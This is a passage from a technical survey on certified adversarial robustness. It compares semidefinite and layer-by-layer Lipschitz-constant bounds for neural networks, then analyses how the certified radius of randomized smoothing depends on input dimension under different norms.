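GeoLIP improves on the product by a factor of nearly 10,000 at eight layers, but its accuracy is unclear. The ratio of 7.4 combines the error of the relaxation, the gap between the formal and true constants, and whatever the sampling missed. Wang and colleagues left open whether any guarantee independent of the network holds here. For seven hidden layers, the layer-by-layer argument from the previous section gives only a limit in the thousands.

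### Running times

For two-layer networks under ℓ∞ perturbations, the semidefinite relaxation took 22 seconds with 8 hidden units and 71 seconds with 256, while LiPopt took 26 minutes and 45 minutes, respectively. These times are averages per class on a workstation with 48 processors and 258 GB of memory. At 71 seconds per pair, the relaxation would take about 53 minutes to bound all 45 pairs of classes for the 256-unit network.

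Running time depends heavily on the formulation. For ℓ2 perturbations and 256 units, the relaxation and LipSDP both returned 18.590, but the relaxation took 4.1 seconds and LipSDP took 758. One likely reason is that the relaxation needs only 257 vectors, whereas LipSDP's matrix also has a row for each of the 784 inputs. GeoLIP's dual program for ℓ∞ is also slow, at 976 seconds, but Wang and colleagues could extend it to deeper networks.

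Running time also depends on the software. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, report 55 seconds for LipSDP on an MNIST network that seems to have the same shape. They describe it as having 128 hidden units, but its 203,530 parameters imply 256.

### Replacing the solver

General-purpose solvers run out of memory before running time becomes the limit, because they use interior-point methods, whose memory use rises steeply as the matrix grows. On a server with 528 GB of memory, LipSDP failed on a small convolutional MNIST network whose matrix has 4,021 rows.

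Wang, Hu and colleagues avoided these solvers by moving the matrix condition into the objective. A form of LipSDP minimizes a number ζ subject to the condition that a certain matrix C has no positive eigenvalue. Their method, LipDiff, minimizes

ζ + ρ·max(0, largest eigenvalue of C)

by gradient descent on a graphics processor. If ρ is large enough, the minimum is the same as before. To find a sufficient ρ, they added a constraint that changes nothing in the original problem: a unit's output cannot change by more than the Lipschitz constant of the layers leading to it allows. This limits the trace of the dual solution, and the limit serves as ρ.

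Every value reached during the descent is a sound bound if the largest eigenvalue is computed exactly, so a user can stop at any time. The Lanczos algorithm finds this eigenvalue faster but, like the power method, approaches it from below, so the implementation also computes it exactly.

| Network | Rows in the matrix | Product | LipSDP | LipDiff | LipDiff's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 | 29 s |
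| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 | 3 min |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 | 46 min |

In the first row, LipDiff is 1.7% above the optimum, so the guaranteed factor rises from 1.253 to about 1.27. In the second row, a slower variant that uses exact eigenvalues throughout reached 13.08, so LipDiff stopped at least 13% above the optimum. For the CIFAR-10 network, which has 1.3 million parameters and 80% accuracy, the slower variant was still at 18.52 when it reached the ten-hour limit. The gap between LipDiff's 14.82 and the optimum is unknown.

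The largest network they tried was AlexNet, an early classifier for the ImageNet photo collection. Their bound is 73% below the product of the layer constants. They got it by cutting AlexNet into sub-networks, bounding each one and multiplying the results, a shortcut that Fazlyab and colleagues had proposed for LipSDP. Like the product of the layer constants, a bound computed this way can be well above the LipSDP bound for the whole network. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) adds that cutting between layers makes deep networks easier to handle but doesn't help with wide layers.

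### Working one layer at a time

LipSDP's matrix links each layer only to its neighbours. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this to replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy. The method also has a parameter for tightening the bound. According to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), the method is valid only when this parameter is zero, because the other settings have the same flaw as LipSDP-Network.

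Xu and Sivaranjani eliminate the layers in order. Let Wi be the weight matrix of layer i and let Λi be the diagonal matrix of LipSDP's weights for its units. Starting from M0 = I, they compute

Mi = Λi − ¼·Λi·Wi·Mi−1⁻¹·Wiᵀ·Λi.

LipSDP's condition holds if and only if every Mi has only positive eigenvalues, with one extra term at the last layer for the output. ECLipsE can lose accuracy because it chooses the Λi one at a time, looking ahead only to the next weight matrix, while LipSDP chooses them all together. With one hidden layer there is only one Λ to choose, so ECLipsE solves LipSDP exactly and keeps the factor of 1.253. In deeper networks, the early choices may be poor for the network as a whole.

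A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, gives all the units in a layer the same weight,

λi = 2 / (largest eigenvalue of Wi·Mi−1⁻¹·Wiᵀ),

and has no semidefinite program to solve. The formula also limits what it can achieve. The eigenvalues of Mi all lie between λi/2 and λi, so each hidden layer improves on the product of the layer constants by a factor of at most √2. On GeoLIP's network with 256 hidden units the product is 35.7, so ECLipsE-Fast could not return less than 25.3, compared with LipSDP's 18.6.

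ECLipsE-Fast can overestimate the formal ℓ2 constant by an arbitrarily large factor, even with two hidden units. For example, suppose the first unit receives one input with weight 100 and has output weight 0.01, and the second receives another input with weight 1 and has output weight 1. The formal constant is √2, but ECLipsE-Fast returns about 71. LipSDP-Layer, the variant of LipSDP with one weight per layer, returns about 50. LipSDP-Neuron avoids this problem because it can give the two units different weights.

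ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast are faster than LipSDP on deep networks. For h hidden layers of w units each, Xu and Sivaranjani report that computation grows like h⁴w⁴ for LipSDP, hw⁴ for ECLipsE and hw³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth multiplies the computation by 16 for LipSDP and by 2 for the other two. On random networks with 80 units per layer and a limit of 15 minutes, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, whereas both versions of ECLipsE reached 100. With 50 layers of 1,000 units, ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds, while ECLipsE needed more than half an hour once the width reached 300.

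Where comparison was possible, ECLipsE gave bounds close to those of LipSDP-Neuron, and its fast version gave bounds close to those of LipSDP-Layer. Most of this evidence comes from networks with random weights. All the methods also gave similar bounds on the four trained networks, which were three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons.

Xu and Sivaranjani also ran LipDiff, and their results conflict with its designers' claim that its bound never exceeds the product. On moderately deep random networks the bound was 10 to 100 times the product, and on some 50-layer networks it was 10,000 to a million times the product. A poor starting point could be the cause. LipDiff normally starts from a solution that reproduces the product. When Wang, Hu and colleagues started it from random values on the convolutional MNIST network, it ended at 2,202 instead of 14.76. Depth may also contribute,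 because any remaining eigenvalue error is multiplied by ρ, which contains products of squared layer norms.

Layer-by-layer conditions also work for other architectures. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treat the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system, which lets them include convolutional, pooling and residual layers. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives similar conditions for activations that are poorly described by limits on individual slopes, and for feedforward networks, splitting the conditions by layer does not change the solution. Pauli and colleagues still called scaling to deep state-of-the-art networks an open problem. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also calls for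 more work on the trade-off between scale and tightness.

### Which methods keep the constant factor

| Method | Perturbations | Factor with one hidden layer | With more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLIP | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 1.78 and 1.253 | limit grows exponentially with depth |
| LipSDP-Neuron | ℓ2 | 1.253 | limit grows exponentially with depth |
| Xue and colleagues, zero setting | ℓ2 | 1.253 | same as LipSDP-Neuron |
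| LipDiff | ℓ2 | 1.253 if run to convergence | same as LipSDP-Neuron if run to convergence |
| ECLipsE | ℓ2 | 1.253 | none known |
| ECLipsE-Fast, LipSDP-Layer | ℓ2 | none | none |

The faster solvers in this table are all for ℓ2 perturbations. LipDiff's penalty should carry over easily to ℓ∞ for two-layer networks, because the relaxed matrix X has ones on its diagonal. Its trace is therefore already fixed at the number of vectors, and no extra constraints are needed to find ρ. For larger networks, the solvers' ℓ2 bounds can still be converted to ℓ∞ bounds. LipDiff's 14.82 for the CIFAR-10 network becomes 14.82 × √3072 ≈ 821, which is sound but could be up to 55 times larger than a direct bound of the same quality.

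## Do certificates based on random noise depend on the dimension in the same way?

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without bounding the network's Lipschitz constant. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which runs the network on many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise and outputs the most common prediction. The method uses only the network's predictions, so it works for networks far too large for a semidefinite program. For ℓ2 perturbations, the formula for the certified radius does not contain the number of inputs m. For ℓr perturbations with r above 2, the radius shrinks as m grows. It shrinks fastest for ℓ∞, the norm for which the semidefinite bounds have a dimension-free factor.

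### The ℓ2 radius

Let the noise have standard deviation σ in every input, and let p be the probability that the original network, called the base classifier, assigns a noisy copy of x to the top class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above ½, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's output. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the Gaussian quantile, the number that a standard Gaussian stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives R = 1.16.

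To prove this, let U be the set of inputs that the base classifier assigns to the top class. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ, and we need the smallest probability that U could have after the move. At a point z, the ratio of the new density to the old one is

exp((⟨δ, z − x⟩ − ‖δ‖2²/2)/σ²),

which depends only on ⟨δ, z − x⟩ and increases with it. In the worst case, U therefore consists of all points where ⟨δ, z − x⟩ is below some threshold. Before the move, this inner product is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖2, so U has probability p if the threshold is σ‖δ‖2·Φ⁻¹(p). The move raises the mean to ‖δ‖2², and the probability of U falls to

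Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖2/σ),

where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. This is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖2 is below R. The dimension drops out because only the component of the noise along δ matters, and that is a one-dimensional Gaussian for every m.

The formula also has the form of a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues note that later work showed that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The noise level σ sets this bound, whatever the base classifier is.

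Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower confidence bound on p, accepting a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if the network gives every copy the same label, this bound is only 0.99993, which limits R to 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photo took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict the class probabilities, puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images by sampling at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

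Some papers describe a "curse of dimensionality" for ℓ2 as well. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a theorem of Wu and colleagues that limits the ℓ2 radius to 5/√m times a quantile of the noise vector's length. But a Gaussian noise vector has length about σ√m, so the limit for Gaussian noise is about 5σ in every dimension m.

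### Converting the radius to other norms

For r up to 2, ‖δ‖2 never exceeds ‖δ‖r, so R is also a valid ℓr radius. For r above 2, ‖δ‖2 can be as large as m^(1/2−1/r)·‖δ‖r, so we have to divide R by that factor:

| r | m = 784 | m = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 12.2 | 87.4 |
| ∞ | 28 | 388 |

With pixel values from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues' highest certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 49%. Converted to ℓ∞, this radius is 0.0013, about a third of one of the 255 intensity steps. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, describe attacks of 8 and 16 steps per pixel as widely studied. Certifying against 8 steps would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the noise level σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference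 between black and white.

A better analysis of Gaussian noise cannot reduce this loss. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every δ with ℓ2 norm greater than R, some base classifier with the same p changes its smoothed output at x + δ. The perturbations certifiable from p alone therefore form exactly an ℓ2 ball, and the conversion already gives the largest ℓr ball inside it. Three papers in 2020 showed that changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem for r > 2, although Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other distributions would suit other norms.

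### Other noise distributions

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent across inputs, with the same symmetric, continuous distribution of variance σ² in each. Let p be at least ½ and let p2 be the probability of the runner-up class. The largest ℓr radius that holds for every base classifier with these probabilities is at most

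σ/(2√2·m^(1/2−1/r)) · (1/√(1 − p) + 1/√p2).

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the inputs. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√m, while changing every input by ε changes the sum by εm. A change of order σ/√m per input is therefore enough to alter the majority. With two classes and p = 0.99, the bound is about three times the Gaussian radius for every m and every r ≥ 2.

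As p approaches 1, this ratio grows without limit, so the theorem does not rule out that some other noise does much better on very confident predictions. Kumar and colleagues mostly ruled this out for generalized Gaussian noise, which has density proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q) in each input, with q ≥ 1. Their second bound stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian radius, provided p and p2 are not exponentially close to 1 and 0.

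Uniform noise on the cube [−b, b]^m is worse than Gaussian noise for ℓ∞. If every input shifts by ε, the shifted cube overlaps only a fraction (1 − ε/2b)^m of the original, so the ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/m for every p. For uniform noise in an ℓ1 ball of radius b, Kumar and colleagues prove a limit of 2b/m for every r. The noise in each input has a standard deviation σ of only about √2·b/m, so this limit is about √2·σ and does not shrink relative to the noise as m grows. Their description of it as an even worse dependence on the dimension is therefore misleading.

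Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution, including one with correlations between inputs. They require that whenever the top two class probabilities differ by more than Δ, the smoothed classifier is stable against ℓr perturbations of size ε, whatever the base classifier. Shifting the noise by such a perturbation can then change the probability of any set by at most Δ. They deduce that for r above 2, at least 99% of the inputs must receive noise with a variance of order at least

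ε²·m^(1−2/r)·(1 − Δ)/Δ².

For ℓ∞, the standard deviation therefore has to grow like √m. With the explicit constant in the lower bound, certifying 8 intensity steps on ImageNet with Δ = 0.5 requires root-mean-square noise of at least 155 steps per pixel. Gaussian noise would need about 4,600 steps, so the constant is loose, but both grow at the same rate.

In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) also worked out which shapes of noise suit which norms. For ℓ1, the best level sets are cubes, and switching from Laplace noise to uniform noise on a cube raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 40% to 49% at ℓ1 radius 1. For ℓ∞, the best shape is a complicated polytope that a sphere approximates within a constant factor. As this suggests, spherical noise did better than cubical noise against ℓ∞ perturbations in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

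### The argument from cotype

Yang and colleagues proved the most general limit, in which the noise distribution may vary arbitrarily from one input to another. For a given norm and numbers ε, s and a, they impose two conditions:

- Robustness: if ‖x − y‖ < ε, any class with probability at least ½ + s at x has probability at least ½ at y, for every base classifier.
- Accuracy: if ‖x − y‖ ≥ 1, some base classifier returns a class with probabilities that differ by at least a between x and y.

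Their theorem states that there are universal constants c and K such that, if s/a < c,

ε ≤ K·(s/a)^(1/4)/C2,

where C2 is the cotype-2 constant of the perturbation norm, which measures how much shorter random signed sums can be than in Euclidean space. For ℓr with r above 2, C2 grows like m^(1/2−1/r), so ε shrinks at least as fast as the radius from Gaussian noise. For r up to 2, the theorem gives a constant limit, so the radius cannot grow with m either.

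The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions. The robustness condition implies that a set with probability ½ at y has probability at most ½ + s at x. Let G(t) be the largest probability at x of any set with probability t at y. The best set takes points in decreasing order of the ratio of the density at x to the density at y, so G is concave. Since G(0) ≥ 0, G(½) ≤ ½ + s and G(1) = 1, concavity gives G(t) ≤ t + 2s for every t. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set, is therefore at most 2s. By the accuracy condition, inputs at distance 1 or more have distributions at total variation distance at least a.

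Total variation distance is half the ℓ1 distance between densities, and the square root of an ℓ1 distance is a Euclidean distance. For single numbers, we can see this by representing u ≥ 0 by the function that is 1 on [0, u] and 0 elsewhere. The squared Euclidean distance between the functions for u and v is then |u − v|. This gives a map into Hilbert space that sends inputs less than ε apart to points at most √(2s) apart, and inputs at least 1 apart to points at least √a apart.

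Two theorems of Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn turn this map into a linear one, as long as s/a is at most 1/162. The linear map T goes into the space ℓ0.99, which is close to ℓ1, and after rescaling it satisfies

‖x‖ ≤ ‖Tx‖ ≤ D·‖x‖ for every x, with D of order (s/a)^(1/4)/ε.

When the perturbation norm is ℓ∞, the basis vectors e1, …, em each have norm 1, so their images under T each have length at least 1. Because ℓ0.99 has a bounded cotype-2 constant, a random signed sum of these images has length at least √m/1.43 on average. But every signed sum of the basis vectors has ℓ∞ norm 1, so its image has length at most D. Hence D is at least √m/1.43, and ε is at most of order (s/a)^(1/4)/√m. For another norm, the same argument uses the vectors whose random sums are shortest relative to their lengths, and C2 replaces √m.

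### Is the accuracy condition too strong?

Yang and colleagues call their accuracy condition very mild because the base classifier that tells x from y can be arbitrary. But for ℓ∞, the condition applies to every pair of images at distance 1, including pairs that differ in a single pixel. A useful classifier may not need to tell such images apart.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If we enlarge a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel in a 4 × 4 block, averaging over the blocks recovers the original and divides the noise by 4, so σ can be four times as large without loss of content. The ℓ2 radius then grows by a factor of 4, in proportion to √m, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This noise hides single-pixel differences, so it fails the accuracy condition as m grows, but it does not harm classification. The barrier therefore applies fully only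 when a few inputs can determine the class. The noise cannot be increased by as much if the extra pixels carry fine detail that the classifier needs.

### Why ℓ∞ is favourable for one method and unfavourable for the other

The factor of 1.78 for two-layer networks limits the error in computing a fixed network's constant, while the smoothing theorems limit the radius itself for a given p and amount of noise.

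Two linear classifiers with 784 inputs illustrate the difference. One outputs the sign of the first input, and the other outputs the sign of the sum of all inputs. Let x lie at a Euclidean distance of 1.16 from each boundary. Gaussian smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged, so with σ = 0.5 both have p = 0.99 and an exact ℓ2 radius of 1.16. Converting this to ℓ∞ gives both a radius of 1.16/28 ≈ 0.042, which is exact for the sum but 28 times too small for the single input. A certificate that uses only p has to be valid for both classifiers, whereas a method that uses the weights can compute ‖w‖1 and find both radii exactly. Smoothing is limited by missing information rather than computing time, so its limits hold even if P = NP.

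Both theories involve cotype-2 constants, but of dual norms. Semidefinite bounds depend on the constant of the gradient's norm, ℓr*, and this constant stays bounded as the dimension grows if r ≥ 2. Smoothing depends on the constant of the perturbation's norm, ℓr, which stays bounded if r ≤ 2.

| Perturbation exponent r | Efficient approximation of a two-layer network's formal constant | Smoothing radius as m grows, with σ and p fixed |
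|---|---|---|
| 1 | exact | constant |
| between 1 and 2 | no constant factor, if P ≠ NP | constant |
| 2 | within 1.253 | constant |
| above 2 | within 1.78 | falls like m^(1/r−1/2) |
| ∞ | within 1.78 | falls like 1/√m |

### Ways around the barrier

A certificate can avoid the barrier by using more information than p. Standard smoothing relies on p alone, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes as the property that lets it work with any classifier. Yang and colleagues mention a method by Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) that computes many statistics of the base classifier but is about 100 times slower. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure the class probability under a second noise distribution. Under assumptions they call mild, they prove an ℓ2 radius of order √m, which would convert to an ℓ∞ radius that does not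 shrink as the dimension grows.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses the base classifier's Lipschitz constant to derive an improved radius. For ℓ∞, a simple version of this idea removes the dependence on m. Suppose the base classifier outputs scores, and the lead of the top score over any rival has ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant at most L. Averaging over noise cannot increase this constant, because a perturbation δ changes the lead on each noisy copy by at most L‖δ‖∞. The smallest average lead over any rival, divided by L, is therefore a valid ℓ∞ radius. A semidefinite program can compute such an L, but the network then has to be small enough for that program, which gives up smoothing's main advantage of scaling to large networks.

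*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives different inputs different amounts of noise. If input i receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σi, rescaling the inputs turns Cohen and colleagues' result into an ℓ∞ radius of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√(Σ 1/σi²).

If all but k input coordinates can take very large noise, this is close to σ·Φ⁻¹(p)/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on the other k. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers such noise too. The improvement is possible only because the classifier no longer distinguishes inputs that differ only in the coordinates with large noise.

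Restricting the attacker has a similar effect. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise only to the network-traffic features that an attacker can directly control, and certifies only changes to those features. There are roughly 14 to 27 of them, so converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ divides the radius by only the square root of that number. Even so, covering ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.05 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.19 to 0.26, while the certificates reach only 0.05 or 0.15.

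Discarding ambiguous noisy copies to raise p can produce false certificates. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, in which a confidence filter keeps only the copies below −1 or above 1. At x = −0.1, one class gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the class changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The formula remains valid if the set of retained inputs is convex. For other filters, counting the discarded copies in the total gives a sound radius, which in this example is exactly 0.1.
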